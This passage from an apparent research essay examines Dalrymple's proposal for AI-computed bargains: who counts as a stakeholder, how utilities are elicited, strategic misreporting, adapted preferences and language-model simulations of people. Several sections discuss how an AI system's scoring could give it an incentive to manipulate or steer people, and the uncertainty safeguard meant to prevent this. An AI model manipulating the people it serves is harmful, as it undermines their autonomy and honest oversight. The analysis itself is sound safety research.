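The downstream district can at least vote against policy B. A fishing town further down the river, in the delta, gets no report and no vote because nobody put it on the list of parties. The first premise of the argument for computed bargains is that the listed stakeholders are the people whose agreement matters. Dalrymple has proposed two standards for a good outcome that imply very different lists.

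### Decision-makers and citizens

Dalrymple's 2022 post requires the new AI strategy to be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter strategically for AI. The improvement is judged by the preferences that each decision-maker has, or would have if well informed. The standard is about feasibility. Dalrymple was optimistic that decision-makers could negotiate the adoption of a strategy that meets it, and he thought that any other strategy would need unrealistic political victories. His second standard, from *A list of core AI safety problems* a year later, is fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, or as close to that as possible.

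A policy can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that policy B holds back water in summer, which damages the delta's fishery, and that policy C holds back less:

| | Upstream district | Downstream district | Delta town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Policy C | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The two districts own the dams and pumps, so they can implement a policy without anyone else. B meets the 2022 standard because both districts gain, but it fails the 2023 standard because the town drops from 5 to 3. Policy C is a Pareto improvement for all three, although the town could fairly complain that it gets none of the gains. C looked wasteful next to B when the table included only the districts, because the table left out the town's loss under B.

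Dalrymple's safety limits might still protect the town. If the minimum they guarantee to everyone covers the fishermen's livelihoods, the model checker should reject B. But such a guarantee gives outsiders no share of the gains, and it covers only the harms that somebody thought to specify. If the town took no part in writing the specification, its fishery may have been left out.

The coalition standard doesn't even protect the whole coalition, because a weighted majority can gain while a minority of the decision-makers loses.

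Dalrymple also had a practical argument for a bargain that is good for everyone. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's walkthrough, he says that decision-makers will find it easier to join a coalition, instead of racing each other to build AI, if there is a good story about how the coalition will leave everyone better off. The argument depends on them believing that even the winner of a race would run a real risk of catastrophe. It's a good reason to include governments and companies that could race, but it doesn't apply to the fishing town, which couldn't.

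He cautions that adopting the OAA also requires "saying something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and gives citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people from the future as candidates. These categories overlap, so a solver that treated them all as parties would count some people more often than others. It would count a Catholic engineer in Brazil four times, through her country, religion, company and generation, but somebody with no religion or employer only twice.

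### A vote cannot first settle who votes

Drawing up the list democratically may not settle disputes about it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, use "stakeholders" for all the actors that an AI system affects, which often includes the public at large. They recommend that the weights of different groups also be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that nobody can override the public's input with technical arguments. But somebody has to choose the council, and a group that disputes its own weight could also dispute that choice.

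Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A treaty about its future could go to the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be dedicated democrats and still disagree about which vote would count. Holding one of these votes wouldn't settle the dispute, because the losing side could reject the boundary along with the result. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes, since a method for making group decisions works only once the group has been defined.

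A bargain presupposes a defined group too, and the first members also have a motive to keep that group small. If two parties are about to split 100 units equally, admitting a third to the equal split reduces each of their shares from 50 to about 33.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan's conclusion confuses two things that people call democracy. One is a decision method, such as majority voting, which indeed can't determine who should use it. The other is an ideal, which he suggests is about the just distribution of influence, and which can include a standard for who should have influence over what. He compares it to utilitarianism, where nobody can calculate the effects of every act on everyone's well-being, but a utilitarian can still use total well-being to judge rules of thumb, like keeping promises. Similarly, people might be unable to use an ideal of democracy to draw up a new electoral roll before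 each decision, but still be able to use it to recognize that an existing roll is a bad one.

His example of a bad one is a referendum on nuclear tests. The US government can test above Nevada, where the fallout will kill and injure Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry it into Mexico. If only Americans vote, they will choose the border, and their decision will fully comply with the rule that each state's residents decide for that state.

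This answers Whelan's logical point well, because it shows that one can criticise the two districts for leaving out the delta without first holding a vote on who may vote. But it doesn't give anyone the right to write the list. Simmons's distinction between justification and legitimacy applies here, since a person with excellent views about who belongs in the bargain may have no authority to decide it.

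### Everyone affected

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, under which the people whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. For example, Icelanders should have no say in a school board's curriculum in Waco, Texas, because it doesn't affect them, but they should have some say in the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer.

Much of the literature on AI starts from the idea that stakeholders are the people a system affects. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, assume a population of people whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences should therefore ideally count. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) includes people affected indirectly. It treats misalignment as most consequential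 when stakeholders and shareholders are different people, as when an algorithm pursues profit at the public's expense.

The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what the decision turns out to be, and that depends on who makes it. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but points out that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups.

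The solver has the same circularity problem. It needs the list of parties before it can choose a policy, but whether the delta town is affected depends on whether the solver chooses B or C. Goodin's answer is acceptable for a pivotal process, since that would affect everyone on Earth. It is less suitable for a water scheme, because it would require consulting people as far away as Iceland.

Some people are deeply affected by a decision and still shouldn't have a say in it. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on the boundary problem, repeats Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who has no right to help decide whom somebody else marries. Candidates for a professorship don't get to vote on the appointment either. Defenders of the principle that everyone affected should have a say usually reply that it applies only within the limits of people's rights.

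This objection has more force against a bargain than against an election. In an election the suitor would have one vote among many. In a search for Pareto improvements, any listed party that would end up worse off can block a policy, so registering the suitor gives him a veto over the marriage. A firm that sells bottled water would likewise have a veto over better tap water. A solver with everyone on its list therefore needs a rule about which losses count, and that rule is a moral judgement that somebody has to make before the bargaining starts. (Some people also mind when others do well, which can leave no Pareto improvements at all.)

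*Who Should Decide?* finds the all-affected principle more plausible as a claim about how to decide than about who decides. A woman choosing whom to marry should be sensitive to a rejected suitor's feelings, but the choice is still hers. A solver could likewise take into account the interests of eight billion people. That would be a real achievement, but it would not give those people a say, and the first premise is about whose agreement matters.

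### Everyone subjected

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to all and only those who are subject to a decision. Depending on the reading, these are the people whom the decision-maker coerces by threatening sanctions, or those to whom it issues commands that claim authority.

*Who Should Decide?* gives counterexamples to both readings. If you insist on entering my flat, the police may force you to stay out, though you had no part in my decision not to let you in. A teacher claims authority over her pupils, but it would be absurd to call her exams invalid because the pupils didn't help set them.

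The principle can also include too few people. Arrhenius considers a similar principle, that only the people a law binds should help make it, and objects that Swedish law on nuclear plants doesn't bind the Danes, who live just across the water from the plants. The delta town is in the Danes' position, because the two districts take the water without ordering the fishermen to do anything or threatening them. The all-subjected principle fits the parts of Dalrymple's plan that would work like laws, such as global limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train AI, but it would leave out many people whom the physical parts harm.

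Even the chance to vote may not bind a person to the result. In another case from the chapter, some of your neighbors hold a referendum on beautifying your street. You don't care about the scheme and don't vote, and the majority chooses an expensive version. According to the chapter, you don't owe a contribution just because you could have voted. If so, someone whom the solver lists as a party without offering her a vote has even less reason to think the result binds her.

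The chapter concludes that no general principle determines who should decide, because the answer depends on the point of the practice, what is feasible, and what people have been led to expect. Its author, an Italian who lived in Britain, minded being excluded from the Brexit referendum more than from the 2016 US presidential election, although the American result mattered more. Letting long-term EU residents vote on Brexit would have been feasible, and the referendum threatened to change the terms on which they had moved to Britain. On this view, the delta town would have a stronger claim to a place in the bargain if it had built its harbour in reliance on an old water treaty than if it simply wanted more fish. That seems right, but it means that somebody has to investigate such facts case by case before the solver can run.

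### Parties who cannot answer

Unlike the fishermen, future people and animals cannot be consulted, and they are not among the "all citizens" of Dalrymple's second standard. But he also asks for improvements from a depersonalised well-being perspective, which could in principle include them.

Kolly and Segerie mention future people as possible parties, and an official might bargain on their behalf. Because of the OAA's shutdown timer, a ten-year policy would earn no reward for serving the interests of somebody born in 2150. The official would have to translate those interests into conditions that hold within the ten years, such as a minimum level of groundwater on the last day.

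She would also find it hard to say what her clients gain. A policy changes where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the difficulty this creates the non-identity problem. Somebody who will exist only if the districts adopt B has no utility under "no deployment", so the solver has nothing to compare with that person's utility under B.

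*Future People, the All Affected Principle* asks whether the principle can deal with future generations if democracy is a way of aggregating interests, and at what point this view must give way to an epistemic one, in which a vote is a way of finding the right answer. The epistemic view better describes the official's job, because she has no preferences to pass on and can only try to judge well what would be good for people she knows little about.

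Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need "dedicated others" to represent them. Unlike a child, who may grow up and tell her representative that he got it wrong, the river's salmon can never correct theirs. A biologist can estimate how many fish would survive under B and in what condition, and enter this as the salmon's utility. But there is no fact about what the salmon would accept if informed and reasonable, so she can't be estimating that. The fourth premise of the argument therefore fails for animals even if the numbers are perfect, and any duty to leave them enough water has to rest on something other than real or hypothetical agreement.

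### One party or two

Once everyone is on the list, somebody still has to decide how to group them. Suppose the registered parties split 100 units of extra water equally. Two districts get 50 each. If the downstream district registers its two towns separately, each of the three parties gets 33, and the downstream side gets 67 in total. If it registers ten villages, it gets 91, even though its people need no more water than before. Online votes can have a similar problem. Conitzer and colleagues describe the property that prevents it, false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. Equal division among registered parties doesn't have this property.

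The same arithmetic in reverse produces the joint-bargaining paradox, which goes back to John Harsanyi. Three towns that bargain separately get 33 each. If two of them bargain as one party, they get 50 together, or 25 each. This is surprising because people usually form unions and alliances to become stronger. Here the two towns have given up one of their two claims, and the third town's share rises from 33 to 50.

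Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player whose preferences aggregate those of its members. They find that joining forces doesn't help the members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everybody agrees, but that it can help in other situations. Dalrymple's two standards may therefore encourage opposite behaviour. If a policy has to benefit every party, a group does better registering as many small parties than as one. If a coalition can go ahead without the rest, small countries may do better by forming a bloc large enough that the coalition needs it.

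Population weights solve the simplest version of the problem. If the upstream district has 600,000 people and the downstream district has 400,000, dividing 100 units of water in proportion gives the downstream side 40 units, whether it registers as one party or as two parties of 200,000 that get 20 each. The same is true of the weighted Nash solution, as long as the new parties want the same things as the old one. Whoever runs the bargain still has to count each person only once and decide whether to count seasonal workers, children and the unborn.

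Population isn't the only reasonable basis for weighting stakeholders. International organisations often give each country one vote, whatever its size. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* notes that if people have a say because a decision affects their interests, it isn't obvious that they should all have an equal say. The fishermen, who could lose their livelihoods, might deserve more weight per head than city people who would save a little on their water bills. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that equal weighting, population weighting and their alternatives reflect different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice may need a participatory or institutional justification.

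The weights could also make Dalrymple's two standards conflict. If gains were weighted by population, a country with ten million people and the world's leading AI laboratory would get about an eighth of a percent of them, and it might well prefer to act alone. A larger weight would keep it in the coalition, but the only reason for that weight would be the damage the country could do by leaving, which is a poor reason to give its citizens more than other people.

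Weights also don't help people who are represented only as part of a larger party. Policy A from the original example left the downstream district one point worse off, so that district could block it. If a single basin authority represents both districts and adds up their points, A scores 13 against 10 for no deployment and counts as an improvement for the only party on the list. (The points aren't really comparable, but an authority that represents both districts has to trade off their interests somehow.) Giving the authority the weight of a million people would not restore the downstream district's veto.

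### What a representative can accept

Almost everyone would take part in a global bargain through a representative, if at all. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, "human representatives" settle what is open to negotiation, and ARIA asked for "public, representative input" in its 2024 call for proposals. How much weight a representative's agreement deserves depends on how she was chosen.

If the people of the downstream district authorise a negotiator to sign a water agreement on certain terms, her signature can bind them much as their own would. Elected politicians have a looser mandate. Voters who elected a council to look after roads and schools have hardly authorised it to commit them to an AI policy for decades, and some of them voted for other candidates. Conitzer and colleagues also mention liquid democracy, in which each person can delegate her vote to someone else, who may delegate it further.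 This is closer to individual consent, at least if people can withdraw the delegation.

The organisers of a citizens' assembly draw its members at random so that they resemble the population, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest using such methods to find a group whose feedback approximates everyone's. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but the rest of the population hasn't authorised the members to do anything. If 80 out of 100 members accept policy B after a week of briefings, that is evidence that roughly 80% of the public would accept it after similar briefings. This is still hypothetical consent, and it doesn't show which people would give it.

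A party's gains may be shared unevenly among its members. *Group Bargaining*, by Yoo and Sethi, models two countries negotiating a treaty with winners and losers on both sides, and studies how each country's internal bargaining affects its strength against the other and the inequality among its own people. B may be worth 6 to a district but only 2 to its farmers at the far end of the canal. When their council accepts B, the solver records a gain for the district. The farmers can vote the council out at the next election, but if the policy runs for decades, it will bind the new council too.

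## How preferences are elicited and estimated

The second premise of the argument for computed bargains is that the system has information about how much each policy is worth to every stakeholder, for example that policy B is worth 6 to the district and only 2 to its farmers at the far end of the canal. This information has to come from the world model's forecasts and from what people tell the elicitors.

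### From a conversation to a utility

A farmer in the downstream district tells an elicitor that she doesn't want the river to run low in August. The elicitor asks what she uses the water for and how low is too low. It then writes a condition in the formal language of the world model, for instance that the flow at the bridge stays above two cubic metres per second every day in August. A second elicitor searches for simulated summers that meet this condition but she would hate. It finds one in which plenty of water passes the bridge but the water is too salty for her tomatoes, so she adds a condition about salt.

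The solver compares policies by utility, so a stakeholder's conditions have to be converted into numbers. Dalrymple doesn't specify how. The textbook method uses gambles. For example, it assigns 100 to the best summer she can imagine and 0 to the worst. She then chooses between another summer like the last one and a gamble that gives her either the best or the worst. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best summer, another summer like the last one is worth 70 to her.

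Some months later, the modellers discover that pumping from wells lowers the river, so they split the model's single water variable into surface water and groundwater. The farmer's conditions now refer to a variable that no longer exists. Dalrymple's 2022 post calls restating preferences in the terms of a new model "rebasing", the word programmers use for moving work onto a new version of the code.

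Errors can enter at every step, and so can the elicitor's influence:

| Step | A possible error | A possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | She forgets to mention the well she relies on in dry years | The questions draw her attention to some concerns and away from others |
| Translation | A canal below the bridge takes half the water before it reaches her | The elicitor decides what "low" means wherever she was vague |
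| Search for bad scenarios | The model leaves out a crop disease, so no simulated summer includes it | The elicitor selects the scenarios that she sees |
| Numbers | She has little feeling for what a 70% chance means | She answers differently if the elicitor describes the gamble as a 30% chance of ruin |
| Revision | By "water" she meant the river, but the new condition also counts groundwater | The elicitor proposes the new wording, and she approves it without reading closely |

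In principle, she could catch many of these mistakes by reading the formal text. But Dalrymple acknowledges, in the questions and answers under his post, that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He defends formal specifications anyway, because people's informal judgements are "buggy and inconsistent" and because laws, a kind of formalised bright line, seem to have done a lot to reduce harm. He hopes the best representations will be very compact. He also points to Google's codebase, where at least three humans have reviewed each of several billion lines. AI assistants could explain the text, but he warns that their explanations are often untruthful, so reading them can't replace understanding the text itself.

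The comparison with Google is less reassuring for preferences than for the world model, because a professional reviewer can read the formal text but doesn't know what the farmer wants. The farmer can't read the text, so the simulated summers are the only part of the process that she can judge for herself.

Dalrymple uses people's reactions to such simulations cautiously. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the reactions serve to reveal safety properties that people forgot to specify. The system doesn't train on human approval, so training doesn't reward plans that merely look good to people, which is an advantage over methods that optimise for favourable ratings. The approach protects the safety limits better than the bargain, because people may well notice in a simulation that a safety condition is missing, but nobody is likely to notice that a policy scored 6 should have scored 4.

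### Inferring wishes from behaviour

Many AI researchers try to learn preferences from what people choose. A common assumption is that people tend to choose what they value more, but not reliably. The probability of a choice c is then

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where U is the person's utility and β measures how consistently she acts on it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

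Suppose the farmer irrigates at night 73% of the time and by day the rest. The formula fits if β is 1 and she values irrigating at night one unit more. It fits equally well if β is 0.5 and the difference is two units, or if β is −1 and she prefers the daytime by one unit, which would mean she tends to choose what she likes less. That last reading is absurd, but her choices alone can't exclude it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't exclude such readings either.

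In a conversation, the farmer can explain that electricity is cheaper at night, which is a good reason for Dalrymple to rely on dialogue. But Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people also say one thing and do another. Sometimes their circumstances stop them from acting on their values, and sometimes they are unsure. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference. No elicitor, however good, could find a single utility function that describes such choices exactly.

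Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention. A system that did so would give more weight to decisions people made after long thought. An elicitor could combine this with dialogue by showing the farmer her irrigation records and asking about anything that doesn't match what she said.

### Deliberate uncertainty about human behaviour

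Even if the system knew exactly what the farmer wants, it would still have to predict how a policy would affect her, which depends on how other people react. Dalrymple deliberately keeps the world model vague about those reactions.

To limit side effects, the system's score includes a penalty for making the world diverge from the path it would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. On its own, this penalty would encourage the system to make people do what the model predicts. If the model predicts that farmers would plant wheat next year, the system can reduce its penalty by making sure they do. Dalrymple therefore wants the model to have "a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions and behaviour", meaning that it assigns no single probability to what people will do. If the farmers might have planted either wheat or tomatoes, forcing them to plant wheat causes a large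 divergence in the case where they would have chosen tomatoes, so the system can best limit the largest possible divergence by leaving them alone.

When asked about AI systems that manipulate people, Dalrymple replied that someone could misuse the design by removing this uncertainty and adding a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would probably try to persuade people. The commenter wasn't satisfied with the safeguard either, because almost anything useful an AI system does will change people's lives. The list doesn't define divergence precisely enough to settle which changes count.

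If the safeguard works, it makes the bargain harder to compute. Suppose the downstream district values no deployment at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If its farmers keep their present crops, policy B is worth 80 to the district, a gain of 30. If the steadier supply tempts them to plant thirstier crops, the district runs short and B is worth only 45, a loss of 5. The world model contains a set 𝒫 of probability distributions, and the worst-case gain from B is

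min over p in 𝒫 of (Eₚ[uᵢ | B] − Eₚ[uᵢ | no deployment]).

If 𝒫 leaves both reactions fully open, the gain could be anywhere from −5 to +30. Because the worst case is a loss, the solver can't certify that B benefits the district, although B may well do so. Using the best case instead would certify B, but it would also certify many reckless gambles.

A defender could allow the model some rough knowledge of people. If the probability of a switch to thirstier crops is q, the district's expected gain is 30 − 35q, which is positive as long as q is below about 86%. The solver therefore needs only good evidence that the switch isn't almost certain, and such a loose bound would give an AI system little help in steering anyone. The solver could then still find many Pareto improvements, but the rough knowledge helps less with fairness. If q lies between 20% and 80%, the district's expected gain is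 between 2 and 23, and it's hard to determine a fair share of the benefits for a party whose own benefit is so uncertain.

Another option is to give the solver a second, more detailed model of people and use it only to evaluate finished policies. Choosing the policy with the highest score would favour policies that happen to make people easier to please, such as one whose public announcements lower the farmers' expectations. The more candidates the solver compares, the more likely it is to find such a policy. Selection would therefore reintroduce the incentive to manipulate people that was absent during planning.

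The designers could also look for policies with a better worst case. A version of B that guarantees the district a minimum supply, whatever anyone plants, might have a gain between +1 and +12. This is probably the solution closest to the spirit of Dalrymple's proposal, but the district would give up most of the potential benefit.

Finally, the farmers could narrow the range themselves by promising to keep their present crops for five years. This would make the bad case much less likely without anyone having to model their psychology. Agreement can therefore provide information that the designers deliberately left out of the model.

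The same uncertainty affects the fourth premise, which is about what people would accept. Voting for B is human behaviour too, so a model that leaves open what farmers plant should also leave open how they vote. The premise therefore has to rest on the calculated benefit and the assumption that reasonable people accept what benefits them, rather than on a prediction from the world model.

### Language models in place of people

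Long conversations with every stakeholder would take an enormous amount of time, so a language model might be used to answer for people nobody has interviewed. As with the preference predictors for patients, an accurate answer would not be consent, but it could support the second premise.

Some of the results are encouraging. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to a large social survey. It matched the participants' answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. People's own consistency is a good benchmark, because a simulation shouldn't be expected to predict a person's answers better than she repeats them.

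*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) gives less reason for confidence. It reports 19 preregistered studies with a representative US panel, comparing each participant with a "digital twin", a language model given that person's extensive earlier answers. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations given only demographic details. The twins' answers correlated with the participants' real answers at only about 0.2.

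These two figures are compatible. If nearly everybody rates clean water 9 out of 10, a model that always answers 9 will be very accurate without using any information about any particular person. Bargaining depends on how people's preferences differ, so the correlation matters more here. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate political views. Newer models may do better, but a bargain based on twins like these would represent the poor least accurately.

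Predictions for groups can appear much more accurate. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a system that predicts how residents of Montréal would rate streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. The criteria came from interviews with 28 residents, who gave more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or not. Twelve evaluators then rated 120 images, and a model learned to predict separate scores for six self-identified groups. The model explained 89% of the variation in scores for images not used in training.

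The test used new images but the same twelve evaluators, an average of two per group unless some people belonged to several. The result shows that a model can extend the judgements of a few known people to streets they haven't rated, but not that other members of their groups would agree. Mushkani doesn't authorise the system for decisions about individuals. An elicitor could still sensibly use this kind of model, for example to estimate how the farmer would rate a hundred more scenarios after she has rated twenty.

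Minorities are at particular risk of being misrepresented when the original data are sparse. According to an MIT Media Lab project on simulating residents for city planning, models that extrapolate from poorly attended public hearings may amplify dominant voices and overlook how minorities reason. The project proposes simulating how people reason, not just what they report, and continually updating the simulations. It calls this system an "efficient consensus machine". But a consensus among simulated residents is only a forecast that real residents would agree, and someone would need to test that forecast with them.

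### Simulated stakeholders at the bargaining table

In *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025), simulated stakeholders bargained over an urban design with the help of a mediator. Total utility rose about 16%, from 21.10 to 24.55, and the worst-off group's utility rose from 3.20 to 3.90.

The study's abstract says the scores came from the "same public rubric" but doesn't say whether residents or a language model applied it. If residents did, the result is some evidence that simulated bargaining finds designs that real people like better, but if a language model did, the result shows only that simulated stakeholders reached a design that a model rates more highly.

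Total utility and the worst-off group's utility can both rise without a Pareto improvement. For example, if three groups' utilities change from 3, 8 and 10 to 4, 7 and 13, the total rises from 21 to 24 and the worst-off group gains, but the middle group loses a point and could reasonably object.

*Sharing the Road* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with simulated agreement. Language-model agents negotiated how to divide road space between autonomous and human-driven vehicles. Their deals were usually efficient, dividing up 96% of the road on average across the 43 trials that ended in agreement. But when the human drivers' agent had a fairness objective, removing domain knowledge raised the agreement rate from about 55% to 70% and shortened the negotiations. The transcripts show that the drivers' agent asked for larger safety buffers and more room for people's varying reaction times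 when it had that knowledge, which may explain the difference.

Those demands made agreement harder, but they may be what human drivers need. A representative who knows less about her clients can reach a deal more easily, so a high agreement rate among simulated stakeholders is poor evidence that the real ones would be satisfied.

### Parties who misstate their wishes

The farmer with the tomatoes was trying to tell the truth, but a bargaining solver can give people a reason to lie. Suppose that B is worth 7 to the upstream district and 6 to the downstream one, while another policy, D, is worth 6 to the upstream district and 7 to the downstream one. Deploying neither policy is worth 5 to each. If the downstream district pretends that B is worth only 4 to it, B no longer counts as a Pareto improvement and the solver has to choose D, which gives the district 7 instead of 6. The upstream district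 can do the same by pretending that D is worth only 4. If both districts lie, the solver finds no acceptable policy and both get 5.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this kind of incentive among the problems with optimising aggregate preferences, and economists have shown that it is hard to remove. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a trade whenever both would benefit. Two districts bargaining over water have much the same problem.

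Misreporting has limits. A district that doesn't know its neighbour's utilities can't easily tell which lie would help it, and it may lose a favourable agreement by exaggerating too much. In a population of millions, one person's exaggeration hardly affects the outcome. An auditor can also check some claims, such as how much a farm would lose in a dry summer. But nobody can audit how much the farmer minds the loss, and if an official corrects her figure for that, the bargain no longer uses her own statement of her preferences.

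*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that needs less information. It asks each party only for its preferred direction of change from the current proposal, for example more water in August and less in June. Parties don't report how strongly they feel, so they can't exaggerate it, but they could still lie about the direction. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the process settles on a proposal that no small change would improve for everyone. The method is better suited to quantities that vary smoothly, such as shares of water, than to a choice between two sites for a dam.

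Misreporting also raises the question of whom the elicitor works for. A district would expect an adviser to help it get the best deal, which may include telling it what to exaggerate. If the elicitor instead reports suspected exaggerations to the other parties, the district has a reason to be less open in the conversations used to estimate its utilities. Human negotiators partly solve this by keeping their lawyers separate from the mediator. The OAA could do the same, but then the solver would receive figures that each side's adviser had prepared to get that side a better deal.

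### Wishes adapted to hardship

People may also report their wishes honestly and still ask for too little. Li draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that preferences can adapt to constrained circumstances. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how willing they are to speak up for themselves.

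Suppose people in a village in the delta have always lived on 20 litres of water a day each, which they carry home from a standpipe. They tell the elicitor that a second standpipe would be wonderful. People in a nearby town use 200 litres a day each and would be disappointed with less than 220. A policy that gives the village a second standpipe and the townspeople 220 litres each is a Pareto improvement by everyone's own account, and the villagers may report the greater satisfaction. The villagers would accept the policy, but mainly because they have never had a reason to expect more.

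The safety limits might not help the villagers, because a guarantee of everyone's previous standard of living would protect 20 litres for them and 200 for the townspeople. Dalrymple's depersonalised well-being perspective is more useful, because an outsider can see that 20 litres is very little. But if the outsider's judgement replaces the villagers' figures, the bargain is no longer based on what the villagers want, and Simmons's worry about paternalism applies again.

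A more respectful reply is to improve the conditions under which the villagers answer. The elicitor could tell them how much water their neighbours use and what the budget would allow, then ask again. If they still prefer one standpipe and a new school to piped water, their answer deserves more weight than before. Li also reports a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems and proposed some that differed from the developers'. People who have adapted to hardship in some respects can evidently still have demands that outsiders wouldn't think of.

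### Wishes formed by being asked

Telling the villagers about their neighbours' water will probably change what they want. Kanwal and Tran think this is true of elicitation in general. They cite decades of research in which people's preferences depended on how they were asked. People like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. They may rank options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. The order of survey questions also affects their answers.

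Choosing can change preferences too. After a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. According to the research Kanwal and Tran review, this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Most people's preferences about decades of AI-controlled water management will be like that, so the farmer may leave the conversation with firm views she didn't have when it began.

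In Dalrymple's proposal, uncertainty about human behaviour discourages the deployed policy from steering people, but it doesn't protect stakeholders during elicitation, which happens before there is any policy. Dalrymple wants people to settle normative questions while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. That limit reduces the danger of superhuman persuasion, but the assistants could still influence stakeholders, just as salespeople can influence customers without being smarter than them.

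Preferences can still count when others have influenced them. Patients form preferences about surgery by talking to a surgeon, and nobody thinks this makes their consent less authentic. Kanwal and Tran therefore want to govern the influence of AI systems rather than eliminate it. Among other things, they want limits on manipulation, and they want people's values to change only in ways those people endorse on reflection.

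Two independent elicitors could interview the same farmer with different wording as a simple check. If she scores policy B at 6 with one and 7 with the other, and no deployment at 5 with both, the wording doesn't affect whether B counts as a gain for her. If she scores B at 6 and 3, it does, and the solver shouldn't treat either score as her preference. She could read both interviews and decide which describes her better. This check wouldn't catch an influence that the elicitors share, for instance because the same company trained them.

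Discussion also influences preferences. In Mushkani's street study, participants first rated the images alone, then discussed them in small groups and recorded a collective rating. Mushkani treats the two ratings as different kinds of evidence and doesn't assume that one is a corrected version of the other. Somebody has to decide whether the bargain should use the farmer's private answer or the one she gives after talking with her neighbours. There are good arguments for the second, since she will have heard objections that hadn't occurred to her, but she may also have given in to the loudest neighbour.

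### Whether preferences are the right target

All these problems would remain if the aim were only to record preferences better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. The OAA is more vulnerable to some parts of their criticism than to others.

People can't measure some values on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for one would settle the matter, but an extra $100 a year wouldn't help her decide. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or rate them as equal, so it can't represent her situation.

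Such gaps may be common. In another of Mushkani's studies, participants compared AI-generated images of public spaces after the developers had tuned the image model to people's preferences. They chose "neutral" in 52.4% of the 2,100 comparisons and preferred the tuned model's image in 33.3%. Mushkani interprets a neutral answer as a sign that the comparison has no definite answer under the given criterion, rather than as noise.

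Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a technical remedy: replacing each number with an interval. The farmer might value B between 4 and 8 because she can't weigh a steady supply against the loss of a riverside meadow where her family has always met. The solver could use this interval, but B would then not be certain to improve on a no-deployment value of 5. The model's uncertainty about what B would do widens the range further. More data can reduce that uncertainty but won't necessarily narrow the farmer's own interval, because there may be nothing further to discover about what she prefers.

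Another part of the criticism is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. A record of her reasons would help predict what she thinks about new situations. If the elicitor knows that the farmer objects to low water because of her tomatoes, it can infer that she'll mind less in a year when she grows none, which it couldn't infer just from her rating low water a 3. Such a record would also distinguish Enoch's patient with a phobia from the one with a religious objection.

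The OAA could adopt this part without much difficulty, because it already relies on dialogue and a readable preference model. The solver would still need to turn the reasons into utilities before comparing policies.

The most radical proposal is to align AI systems with norms that suit their social roles. A system that runs a water supply would follow the standards of a good water operator, such as putting drinking water before irrigation and cutting nobody off without notice. People can agree on such standards while wanting very different things for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer many AI systems with different standards to a single powerful system that serves humanity's aggregate preferences.

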